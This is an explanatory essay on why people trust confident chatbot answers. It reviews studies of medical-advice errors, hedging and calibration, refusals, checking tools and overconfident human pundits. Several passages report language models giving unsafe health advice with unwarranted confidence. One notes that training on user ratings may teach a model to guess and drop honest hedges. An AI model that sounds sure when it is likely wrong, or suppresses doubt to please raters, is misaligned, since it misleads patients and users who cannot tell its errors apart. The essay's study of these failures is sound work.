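*The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal eClinicalMedicine, reports that, according to OpenAI, more than 230 million people use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week. If each asked one question and one answer in a hundred were seriously wrong, more than 2.3 million people a week would get one.

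Nobody has a good estimate of how often chatbots give wrong medical answers, and the rate depends heavily on what people ask. Recent chatbots do well on routine questions. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, published in February 2026, found that 426 of 560 chatbot answers about weight-loss surgery, or 76%, earned the top mark for accuracy and comprehensiveness. The chatbots also gave fewer misleading or potentially harmful answers than a group of experts. However, the researchers deliberately picked general questions they expected chatbots to get right. An answer could also miss the top mark just by being incomplete.

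Urgent questions are harder for chatbots. In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported a blinded test of three models on patients' questions about breathing and lung problems. GPT-5.5 did best, and all three answered many questions accurately and safely. But they also made major safety errors, missed warning signs and sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, particularly in acute and high-risk cases. An average across easy and hard questions would hide these failures, and patients who can't tell which kind they are asking would not know when to be careful.

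The eClinicalMedicine editorial gives examples of such errors from a study of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Llama. The chatbots recommended giving water to infants, which is unsafe, and left out emergency precautions about miscarriage. They also suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without asking about the patient's history. Each of these answers would seem fine to a worried parent or patient, and the omissions would be especially hard to notice because they involve no false statement.

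Compared with doctors on a forum, though, newer models look even better than ChatGPT did in 2022. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, published in October 2026, assessors judged replies to health questions from Reddit on ten qualities. Agreement that the replies met the standard was above 90% on nine qualities for Gemini 2.5 Pro and on seven for GPT-5. For replies by people tagged as physicians, disagreement was at least 45% on nine. These are still ratings, and they compare chatbots with people answering for free. One of GPT-5's three weaker scores was for recognising uncertainty, the quality a patient would most need in an answer that turned out to be wrong.

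## Why does a confident answer persuade, and what does admitting doubt cost?

A confident answer persuades partly because it is easy to read, and partly because people who sound sure are often right. The second reason is weaker for chatbots, which sound almost as sure when they are wrong. Admitting doubt makes users less willing to accept an answer, and users strongly dislike refusals. But in recent experiments, users mostly penalized doubt when it was misplaced or when the response gave them nothing they could use.

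### Why easy reading feels like truth

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easily a person takes in information. In many experiments, people judged a statement more likely to be true when it was easy to read, for example because the print stood out clearly or they had seen the statement before. They took this ease as a sign of truth without noticing where it came from.

It is often reasonable to guess that a familiar or clearly written claim is true. Familiar claims are true more often than unfamiliar ones, and a garbled explanation may come from someone who doesn't understand the subject. But a language model writes its mistakes as smoothly as everything else.

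Processing fluency may be one reason lay people trusted GPT-3's medical answers. But neither that study nor any of the experiments below varied fluency alone, so it is hard to say how much it contributes to the appeal of AI answers.

### When confidence is a good sign

The confidence heuristic is the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of accuracy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows when the habit makes sense:

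P(right | sure) = P(sure | right) × P(right) / [P(sure | right) × P(right) + P(sure | wrong) × P(wrong)]

Suppose a speaker is right half the time, and sounds sure in 80% of her right answers and 30% of her wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, she sounds sure in 55, of which 40 are right and 15 are wrong. Her sure answers are therefore right 73% of the time, compared with 22% (10 out of 45) for her unsure ones. A listener who pays attention to her tone can judge which answers are right much better than one who ignores it.

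Now suppose she sounds sure in 95% of both her right and her wrong answers. A sure answer is right half the time, just like an unsure one, so the listener learns nothing from her confidence. How much a listener can learn depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which was 80 to 30 for the first speaker and is 1 to 1 here. Sounding sure more often makes a speaker more believable only if she does it more when she is right.

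Language models can come close to the second case. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 142 factual questions. They asked each question once in full and once with a key detail missing, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters marked whether each answer contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

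The models gave no hedge in 89% of their right answers and 75% of their wrong ones. A reader therefore learned very little from the absence of a hedge, since about 56% of all answers were right, compared with 60% of unhedged ones. Hedges were more informative, because hedged answers were right only 36% of the time, but only about one answer in six had one.

The models also gave little sign that they were guessing. When a question lacked a key detail, a model had to guess what the question was about in order to answer it. Yet the models hedged only 27% of their wrong answers to these questions, compared with 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, and the difference could be due to chance. The overall error rate is weak evidence of how often the models are wrong in everyday use, because half the questions were incomplete and the models had little or no time to reason.

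*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) gives another example of a model whose hedges were informative but rare. When a Qwen model answered from its own knowledge and wrote that it was confident, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 42% when it used phrases like "I believe" and 28% when it used phrases like "not sure". But it used no such phrase in two thirds of its answers, and 59% of those were right, close to its overall rate of about 62%. Users of a model like this should take its hedges seriously but infer little from their absence.

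### What models know and what users think they know

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Researchers can treat the probability of the option it picks as its confidence, which can be a fair guide to how likely the answer is to be right. Users normally see only the text, which may not convey that confidence.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared models' hidden confidence in their answers with the confidence users inferred. Each of 301 participants read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

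With the models' ordinary explanations, participants were not much better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, a model's own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

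Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, but this result needs more caution. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM2 50%. Someone who expected a chatbot to do better than that might have been right about chatbots in ordinary use. Participants' difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones is harder to attribute to the choice of questions, because it doesn't depend on how high their estimates were overall.

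In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", at three different lengths. Participants' estimates followed the wording closely. But the researchers had rotated the wording across questions regardless of whether the answers were right, so it didn't indicate whether an answer was right. The result suggests that people understand expressions of doubt, and that a model can raise or lower their trust just by changing a few words.

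Participants also trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more than a bare statement of about nine words. Yet the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants may have taken length as a sign of knowledge or care. This seems a likelier explanation than processing fluency, since a long explanation takes more work to read.

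*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made users rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources made them rely less on incorrect ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its real confidence. They kept only participants' estimates for explanations that happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In this subset, these estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence, and people who did might learn to rely on its wording even more.

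Matched wording did not help participants choose better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, they gave their own answer after seeing the model's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps someone who can find a better one, and these participants mostly lacked the knowledge to find one.

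### Refusals

A model admits doubt most completely when it refuses to answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US adults 18 questions each, with answers written in advance by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some answers were correct, and some were hallucinations, false answers that the researchers had asked the models to write. For most participants, two or four of the answers were refusals. Some participants saw a brief reason for each refusal, for example that the AI had found conflicting information.

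Participants preferred a wrong answer to no answer. In the group that saw two unexplained refusals, satisfaction averaged 3.75 out of 5 for correct answers, 2.98 for hallucinations and 1.23 for refusals. A model trained purely to maximise these ratings would score higher by guessing than by refusing, even when its guess was certain to be wrong.

Participants could tell hallucinations from correct answers to some extent. Across all groups, they rated the accuracy of correct answers at about 3.9 out of 5 and that of hallucinations at about 3.1. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI's confidence about 10 points higher for correct answers than for hallucinations, and the average for those two was about 46 points higher than for refusals.

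But the refusals in this experiment were a poor example of honest uncertainty. The questions included "Is tap water safe to drink?" and "What happens if you swallow gum?", which most people would expect a chatbot to answer. The researchers also rotated the refusals across questions, so the AI was no more likely to refuse a hard question than an easy one. People would also give low ratings to a librarian who responded to such questions with "I'm unable to answer that question."

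Nahar and colleagues wondered whether people would trust an AI's answers more after seeing it refuse some questions. They didn't, and in this experiment they were right not to, because half the answers were hallucinations whether or not the AI refused anything. A model that refused only when it was likely to be wrong might earn more trust, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Advice that raises questions

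An AI can also express doubt by raising questions about a claim instead of giving a verdict. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 claims true or false, with the option of asking for advice. The researchers wrote the advice themselves in eight styles, with five claims per style. In one style, the advice only stated the key fact. In others, it gave step-by-step reasoning, added tangential context, asked questions or was written to mislead.

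Advice raised the average share of correct judgements from 56% to 72%. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 22 points, the largest gain the researchers list, but participants ranked it third among the styles. Their favourite style surrounded the fact with tangential context. It raised accuracy by 10 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

This is weak evidence that people prefer less helpful advice. Step-by-step reasoning was statistically tied in the ranking with three other styles, including the plain fact, and elsewhere the paper reports the largest gain for the plain fact. Everyone also saw the same five claims in a given style, so a style could look better just because advice helped more with those claims.

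The results for the questioning styles are more relevant to the effects of admitting doubt. One style gave a fact and then cast doubt on what followed from it. For the claim that the baseball player Ty Cobb was born in Atlanta, participants read that he was born in Narrows, Georgia, followed by a question about whether Narrows was part of Atlanta. They ranked this style among the worst, and some complained that it confused them. It produced no clear gain in accuracy. Another style, which consisted only of questions, took participants about 18 seconds longer per claim than the plain fact and did not improve their accuracy, though they ranked it in the middle.

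One style of advice added obvious absurdities to the facts, such as a claim that a baseball player had played underwater ping-pong. It improved participants' accuracy by 18 points, but they did not rank it highly. Because 26 of the 40 claims were false, anything that made participants more suspicious could have raised their scores without making them better at telling true claims from false ones. Participants became more confident after advice in every style, including the one that consisted only of questions.

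### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Hedged answers are a fairer test of how users respond to doubt than refusals, because users can still act on them. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested hedges in a puzzle. A person who could see the finished pattern, but not the pieces or the board, told an AI which pieces to place. If the person asked for "the pink piece" and there were several, the AI might pick the wrong one and report that it had done as asked.

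The researchers showed 210 UK adults recordings of these exchanges, with GPT-4.1 as the AI, and asked whether they would accept each move. Only about 36% of the moves were right. Different groups saw different versions of the AI's message. The last column is calculated as if 36% of moves were right in every group.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Share of accepted moves that were right |
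|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 36% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 44% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 53% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 55% |

With only the original message, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped because they could compare it with what the person had asked for. Hedges helped further when the researchers used the answer key to place them on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Participants accepted 34% of the hedged moves, down from 59% with a description alone. Acceptance of right moves fell only from 79% to 74%, which could be chance. With these hedges, participants decided about as well as those who could see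 the board.

No real system has an answer key, so the researchers also tried hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty. They asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when the probabilities were widely spread. They hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so hedged moves were wrong 69% of the time, barely more than the 64% for all moves.

By Bayes' rule, a listener who knew how weak such a signal was should hardly react to it, but participants had no way of knowing. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, and acceptance of the hedged right moves fell from 87% to 49%. These numbers come from few moves, and the drop for wrong moves could be due to chance. Still, the hedges seem to have discouraged participants from accepting right moves at least as much as wrong ones.

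The experiment was about puzzle moves, so hedges on factual statements might have different effects. The AI was also wrong so often that rejecting a move was usually the right decision. With a more accurate model, misplaced hedges would do more harm because they would cast doubt on more right answers.

A general warning that AI can make mistakes is even less informative than a poorly placed hedge, because it applies equally to every answer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about the risks of using language models for health information reduced people's trust in the models but didn't change how confident they were about deciding when to rely on one. Such a warning may be justified when people trust chatbots too much, but it can't help them identify the bad answers.

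More precise displays of uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that showing uncertainty for each token (a word or part of a word) made people agree with an AI more often without making them better at finding its errors. Perhaps the detail made the AI look careful.

### Do users punish doubt itself?

In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people were more satisfied with answers they thought the AI was confident about. The correlation was 0.64 for correct answers and 0.51 for hallucinations, where 1 would be a perfect match. Because it held for both kinds of answer, it doesn't just reflect a dislike of refusals. But the experiment didn't vary the AI's confidence separately, and participants may have assumed the AI was confident because they liked the answer.

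Other results from the same experiment suggest that unhelpfulness matters more. When refusals were rare, adding a brief reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, although it didn't clearly make the AI seem more confident. When refusals were more frequent, a reason made little difference. Participants gave the AI similar overall ratings whether or not it had refused any questions, but those who strongly disliked uncertainty preferred the AI that never refused. On average, participants were neutral about whether they would rather get some answer than none.

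On balance, users seem mainly to punish doubt that is misplaced or unhelpful. None of these experiments tested this directly by measuring users' satisfaction with an answer that gave its best guess and hedged only where it was likely to be wrong. Poelitz and colleagues came closest, but their main results concern which moves people accepted, and people can accept an answer without liking it.

Even if users don't mind well-placed doubt, they often can't recognise it. Someone who doesn't know the right answer can't tell a hedge on a wrong answer from a needless hedge on a right one. If that person is rating answers for training, they may prefer a confident reply to either, and the model may learn to drop both kinds of hedge.

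## Do money at stake, experience or a chance to check correct the error?

Checking an answer against a good source works best, but many people don't check, and those who already trust chatbots seem least likely to. Paying people for accuracy makes them somewhat less willing to accept wrong answers. Experience with a chatbot's mistakes also makes people more careful, but mainly when someone tells them which answers were wrong.

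### Paying for correct answers

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six hard questions about films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Everyone could decline to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know", and some could also ask an AI. The AI, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time, because the researchers had asked about visual details that people rarely describe online.

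People rarely declined questions when they could ask the AI. In one experiment with 310 people and no money at stake, those who could ask it declined 3% of the questions, compared with 44% for those who couldn't.

In the last three experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining. The table gives the average share of the six questions that people declined or answered correctly.

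| Experiment | AI advice | Declined, unpaid | Declined, paid | Correct, unpaid | Correct, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule stated once | None | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Payment rule stated once | On request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Reminder with every question | None | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Reminder with every question | On request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Reminder, advice shown automatically | None | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
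| Reminder, advice shown automatically | Always | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Payment raised the share of correct answers among people with the AI by 5 to 7 percentage points, but they still scored well below people without it. The share of questions they declined rose by at most 6 points. In the experiment with reminders, paid participants also asked for advice less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But payment doubled accuracy even when the advice appeared automatically, so some people apparently read the advice and rejected it.

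The payment rule helps explain why people with the AI so rarely declined. A right answer gained them 10 cents and a wrong one lost them 10 cents, so anyone who thought an answer was more than 50% likely to be right would expect to gain by giving it. In the first of these three experiments, paid participants without the AI rated their confidence at 37.7 out of 100 on average, while those with it averaged 73.5, high enough for answering to look worthwhile.

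Judging by the averages in the experiment with reminders, a paid participant lost about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 3 cents without it. Money gives people a reason to think harder about their answers, but no information about when they are wrong.

Without payment, the gap in confidence was even wider, at 75.9 with the AI and 29.6 without it. Part of this gap may come from people who wrote "I don't know" and then rated their confidence in that answer. Even if all of them chose zero, average confidence in the other answers given without the AI would have been only about 36.

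### What deliberately wrong advice can show

It is sensible to follow an AI that is usually right, so healthy trust is hard to distinguish from carelessness in a study that uses one. People might stop saying "I don't know" simply because the AI had given them the answer. Marcoccia and colleagues ruled this out by making the advice wrong. Unpaid participants answered 27.5% of questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it, so the advice must have led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right.

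The marking may partly explain the size of that drop. For Monica's vehicle, the researchers accepted "a car" as correct, so a vague guess could earn a mark, while a specific but wrong car model copied from the AI would not.

A more serious limit is that participants didn't know the researchers had chosen the questions to defeat the AI. Chatbots are often good at film trivia. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same questions, all three failed on Monica's vehicle but were frequently right on the others. Someone who expected the AI to be right three times out of four was arguably reasonable, and lost because the questions were unusual. The experiments are good evidence of what happens when people misplace their trust, but they can't show how often people do so in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't test whether people would decline as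 rarely with an AI that was usually right.

### Payment combined with feedback

Payment did more to correct the error in an experiment where people could work out the answers themselves and immediately learned whether they were right. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting first answer is usually wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

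In one experiment with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and received immediate feedback. When these participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

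On puzzles where the AI was wrong, payment and feedback raised accuracy from 31% to 46%. But they also raised accuracy from 42% to 64% on a puzzle that participants had to solve without the AI, so much of the improvement may have come from trying harder. Wrong AI answers still lowered accuracy a lot. Since the same people got both payment and feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

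People had much less information to reason from in the film questions. Someone who has forgotten the colour of a cartoon turtle can't deduce it by thinking harder, so the best response to doubt is usually to decline. Payment is likely to help most with answers that users can work out for themselves.

### Learning from a chatbot's mistakes

Jones and colleagues found that when students were sure of a correct answer, a chatbot's bad record made them harder to persuade only if they had learned the right answers along the way. In two earlier experiments by the same researchers, students felt unsure about the last question, and this feedback protected them less. The chatbot always disagreed with the student on the last question, and the table shows how often students adopted its answer.

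| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The columns come from separate experiments, with 123 and 128 students. The chatbot's record again made no visible difference without feedback, but a large one with it. Even with feedback, 61% of students deferred to a chatbot they knew had been wrong four times in a row. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of students this unsure would have done so by chance.

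Talking to the chatbot made students much more confident but no more accurate. In the experiment with feedback, their average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76%, while the share who answered correctly went from 51% to 47%. The chatbot argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and here too its true claims were no more persuasive than its false ones.

Some students noticed that the chatbot was unreliable and still followed it. Those who had feedback rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong chatbot's advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, although most of them had just followed it. Students without feedback correctly guessed that the always-right chatbot had made fewer errors than the always-wrong one, but the two chatbots persuaded them equally often. A survey of users' trust could therefore understate how often they follow wrong advice.

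Trust in the chatbot was also high from the start. In the last experiment, which recruited adults online and gave them all feedback, the chatbot won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any record. After four correct answers it won 90%, and after two correct and two wrong it won 55%. The first-conversation figure is somewhat inflated because the chatbot was mostly arguing for the correct answer then. In a fairer comparison by Jones and colleagues, a perfect record raised its success rate from 74% to 90%. A good record increases trust, but there isn't much room for it to rise.

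These students got a clear verdict on every answer within minutes, while most chatbot users get one late or never. Human advisers can at least lose clients when their mistakes come to light, although overconfident advisers may not reliably lose business. The experiments also offered no payment for accuracy and covered only five short conversations, so people who have used a chatbot for years may judge it more accurately.

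One longer study suggests that long use of a helpful AI does not necessarily make people better judges. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news headlines and images were real or fake, and discussed their judgements with an AI. Their accuracy improved by 21% on average during the sessions with the AI, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without it had fallen by 15.3%. The study was small and tested whether people could spot fake news, which is a different skill from spotting a chatbot's errors.

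### When a helpful assistant starts giving false answers

Even a well-earned reputation is a poor guide if an assistant's reliability changes. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, with 917 people in Britain and the United States. Participants answered questions about short videos on news and history, such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. They could watch as much of the videos as they liked, and some could also ask an AI assistant that had access to the videos.

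People answered three rounds of three questions. For one group, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds, then without warning gave plausible false answers in the third. The table shows accuracy for videos of one to five minutes, split by whether people had watched the part that contained the answer. Some figures are calculated from the differences that Møller and colleagues report.

| | No AI | Helpful AI | AI giving false answers |
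|---|---|---|---|
| Watched the relevant part | 86% | 93% | 81% |
| Did not watch it | 50% | 85% | 17% |

The helpful assistant benefited participants, especially those who skipped the video. When it began giving false answers, those same people did far worse than they would have with no assistant. The pattern was the same for videos under a minute. Yet participants' confidence in their answers averaged about 4.5 out of 5 in every condition, so they had little idea that anything had changed.

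A minority of people did become more careful with the deceiving assistant. After asking the AI about the shorter videos, people checked 7.9% of answers against the video with the helpful assistant and 15.7% with the deceiving one. For the longer videos, the share rose from 9.9% to 13.8%. Most people didn't check, even though they could always find the correct answer with one click.

People also relied more on the assistant and watched less of the videos as the rounds went on. Good experiences may have made them less careful, or they may have been learning to finish faster. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody faced a deceiving assistant from the first round. It is also unclear how much watching the videos helped, since participants chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways.

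### Giving people a way to check

A Penn State experiment tested whether a checking tool built into the chatbot would help. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), told 477 people they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

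The researchers randomly gave people one of four versions of the assistant. One had no checking tool, and another showed only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. The other two had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Clicking it was optional in one version, but in the other people had to click it before continuing.

The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims as accurate. When clicking was optional, nearly half the participants clicked.

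People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, so comparing them with people who don't check could exaggerate the benefit of checking. The required check avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click. However, the assistant gave everybody false information, so the experiment can't show whether the tool helps people tell true answers from false ones or would make them doubt both.

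Users of the Penn State tool only had to press a button to check an answer. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) instead let 199 people check in their own way. Participants answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. They could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

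Many still accepted wrong answers. Whether people checked depended mainly on their prior attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some people checked everything, which wasted time on correct answers, while others checked nothing and missed every error.

People who consulted other AI sources were more accurate, but people who searched the web were not, probably because of the questions used. Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answer was usually the most common misleading one in the search results. When asked which country has the most forest per person, for example, the chatbot sometimes said French Guiana instead of Suriname. Someone who searched quickly could easily have found the same mistake and taken it as confirmation. Checking works only if the source doesn't share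 the chatbot's error, so watching the original video is a better test than looking for a second opinion online.

### Who corrects the error

People who already trust AI are probably harder to protect from its errors. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with more trust in AI consulted the assistant more often and were more likely to follow its answers. Scores on a short intelligence test predicted neither.

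Knowing the subject may help less than one would expect. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly on their own, but the chatbot persuaded them just as easily. Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more resistant. Yazan and colleagues found that people who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, which suggests that knowing how these systems fail may be more useful than knowing the topic. These are all correlations, and these studies don't show that teaching people about chatbots would protect them in the same way.

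An optional checking tool will therefore tend to reach people who are already inclined to doubt, while a required check would also reach people who trust the answers. If people checked answers before giving a thumbs-up, training on their approval would reward accuracy more. But nobody could check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which 88% of the messages in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking. Required checks make most sense for the few answers that could do serious harm, such as advice to treat cancer with ginger.

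## Do markets for human experts also reward overconfidence?

Human advisers often gain customers by sounding surer than they should. In experiments, buyers of advice favoured the adviser who claimed the most certainty, and sports pundits on Twitter seem to have won more followers by being confident than by being right. But when people could easily see that advisers had been wrong, they trusted those who had sounded sure less than those who hadn't.

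### Advisers competing for buyers

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) set up a small market for advice. In the first experiment, volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, a guesser bought advice from one of four other volunteers.

Advisers gave their estimates as percentages spread over weight ranges. *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise* (Ariely, 2009) gives an example in which a cautious adviser puts 70% on 170–179 pounds and 15% on each adjacent range, while a bolder one puts 100% on 170–179. Before buying, guessers saw each adviser's percentages but not the weights they referred to, so they could compare how sure the advisers were but couldn't judge whether the estimates were plausible.

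In a game where guessers bought advice, the more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, according to a New Scientist report reposted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*. As the game went on, the advisers' estimates became more precise but not more accurate. In later rounds guessers tended to avoid advisers who had already been wrong, but their preference for confidence had a larger effect.

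In a second experiment, each guesser had only one adviser and chose whether to buy the advice. The advisers were still overconfident, and this still helped them sell, but their estimates no longer grew more precise from round to round. Competition between advisers therefore seems to have caused the escalation. In a third experiment, competition led to overconfidence even when some advisers were better than others.

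Buyers had a good reason to favour confidence at first. Moore pointed out that people give narrower ranges on subjects they know better, so precision is often a sign of expertise. But once the other three advisers claim to be nearly certain, an honest one who still says 70% looks like the worst.

Price and Stone's earlier *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004) found a similar preference without any market. College students compared two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident one in all three experiments. Stone said in Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) that people also thought the more confident adviser had been right more often, even when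 that was untrue.

The students may have made an understandable mistake in how they scored the advisers. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that when a question has only two possible outcomes, an adviser can come close to the right answer only by giving an extreme probability. Suppose two advisers both favor the correct outcome on seven stocks out of ten, but one always says 70% and the other always says 95%. The bolder adviser comes closer on those seven stocks, so anyone who counts how often each adviser was closer will prefer her. But her three misses are much worse. By a common measure, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, she scores 0.27 and the cautious adviser 0.21, where lower is better.

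### Pundits

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent 20 years collecting thousands of predictions from hundreds of political experts and reported the results in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that events the experts were 90% confident would happen did so only about 70% of the time.

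Experts who predicted dramatic change did far worse. *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock's article about the book, describes their ten-year forecasts. Optimists gave rosy scenarios an average probability of 65%, and these came true 15% of the time. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios 70%, and these came true 12% of the time.

Tetlock found that how experts thought mattered more than what they believed. Those he called hedgehogs applied one big theory to everything, while foxes drew on many ideas and readily conceded exceptions. Foxes made fewer mistakes, but hedgehogs got more hits on Google. Menand quotes him in *Everybody's an Expert* as saying that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues.

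However, the relation between thinking style and fame was modest. In a passage of the book that Stafforini reproduces, Tetlock reports that balanced thinking had a correlation of 0.37 with being less overconfident and 0.28 with being less in the limelight. The second figure means that thinking style accounts for only about 8% of the variation in fame. Tetlock also thought causation ran both ways, since overconfident experts may be more quotable but may also be keener to seek attention.

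Tetlock said in WNYC Studios' *The guessing game* that hedgehogs would be over-represented among the experts who made the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, even though foxes were more accurate on average. An audience that remembers a pundit's one great success and forgets the failures could sincerely believe it was choosing the more accurate expert.

Television viewers can only watch the pundits that producers choose, so the demand for confidence might come from the media rather than the audience. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, tried to separate the two by studying Twitter, where anyone could make predictions and people chose whom to follow. They collected more than a billion tweets around the 2012 baseball playoffs and used software to pick out 1.6 million predictions. They measured confidence by the strength of the wording, so "the bears will destroy the dogs" counted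 as confident and "the bears will beat the dogs" did not.

They then estimated how confidence and accuracy related to follower count, controlling for factors such as the account's age and how often it tweeted.

| | Extra followers for predicting every game correctly | Extra followers for always being confident |
|---|---|---|
| Professional pundits | 3.5% | almost 17% |
| Amateur pundits | 7% | almost 20% |

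The similar results for amateurs, who have no producer to please, suggest that audiences themselves like confidence. But the study can't show that confidence caused the extra followers. Pundits who already had a large audience may have been bolder, and followers may have liked "destroy" because it is a livelier word than "beat", not because it sounds more confident.

The small reward for accuracy is even harder to interpret. People gain followers over years, but Smith and Wooten measured accuracy over one set of playoffs. Among the well-known accounts they cite, ESPN made 27 predictions and the former football coach Lou Holtz made nine. With nine predictions, luck alone would typically move a pundit's accuracy by about 17 percentage points. According to Science 2.0, professionals were right 47% of the time and amateurs 45%, so they showed little sign of skill for followers to reward.

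Baseball results are public within hours, so anyone could check each of these pundits' predictions. But a follower would have had to record every prediction to know a pundit's accuracy, and most followers lost nothing when a prediction failed. Tetlock made a similar complaint about politics, saying that no society had a widely trusted method of scoring pundits' predictions.

### Forecasters who care about their reputation

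Forecasters can distort what they say even when their customers aren't naive. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) presents two models in which everyone reasons correctly and the true outcome always becomes known. Forecasters become cautious in one model and exaggerate in the other.

Both models start with an honest forecast. Suppose the public consensus is that the economy will grow by 2%, and a forecaster's own research points to 4%. Her best estimate is an average of the two, weighted by how precise each is:

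honest forecast = (τ × s + ν × μ) / (τ + ν)

Here s is the result of her own research and τ is its precision, while μ is the consensus and ν is its precision. If her result and the consensus are equally precise, her honest forecast is 3%.

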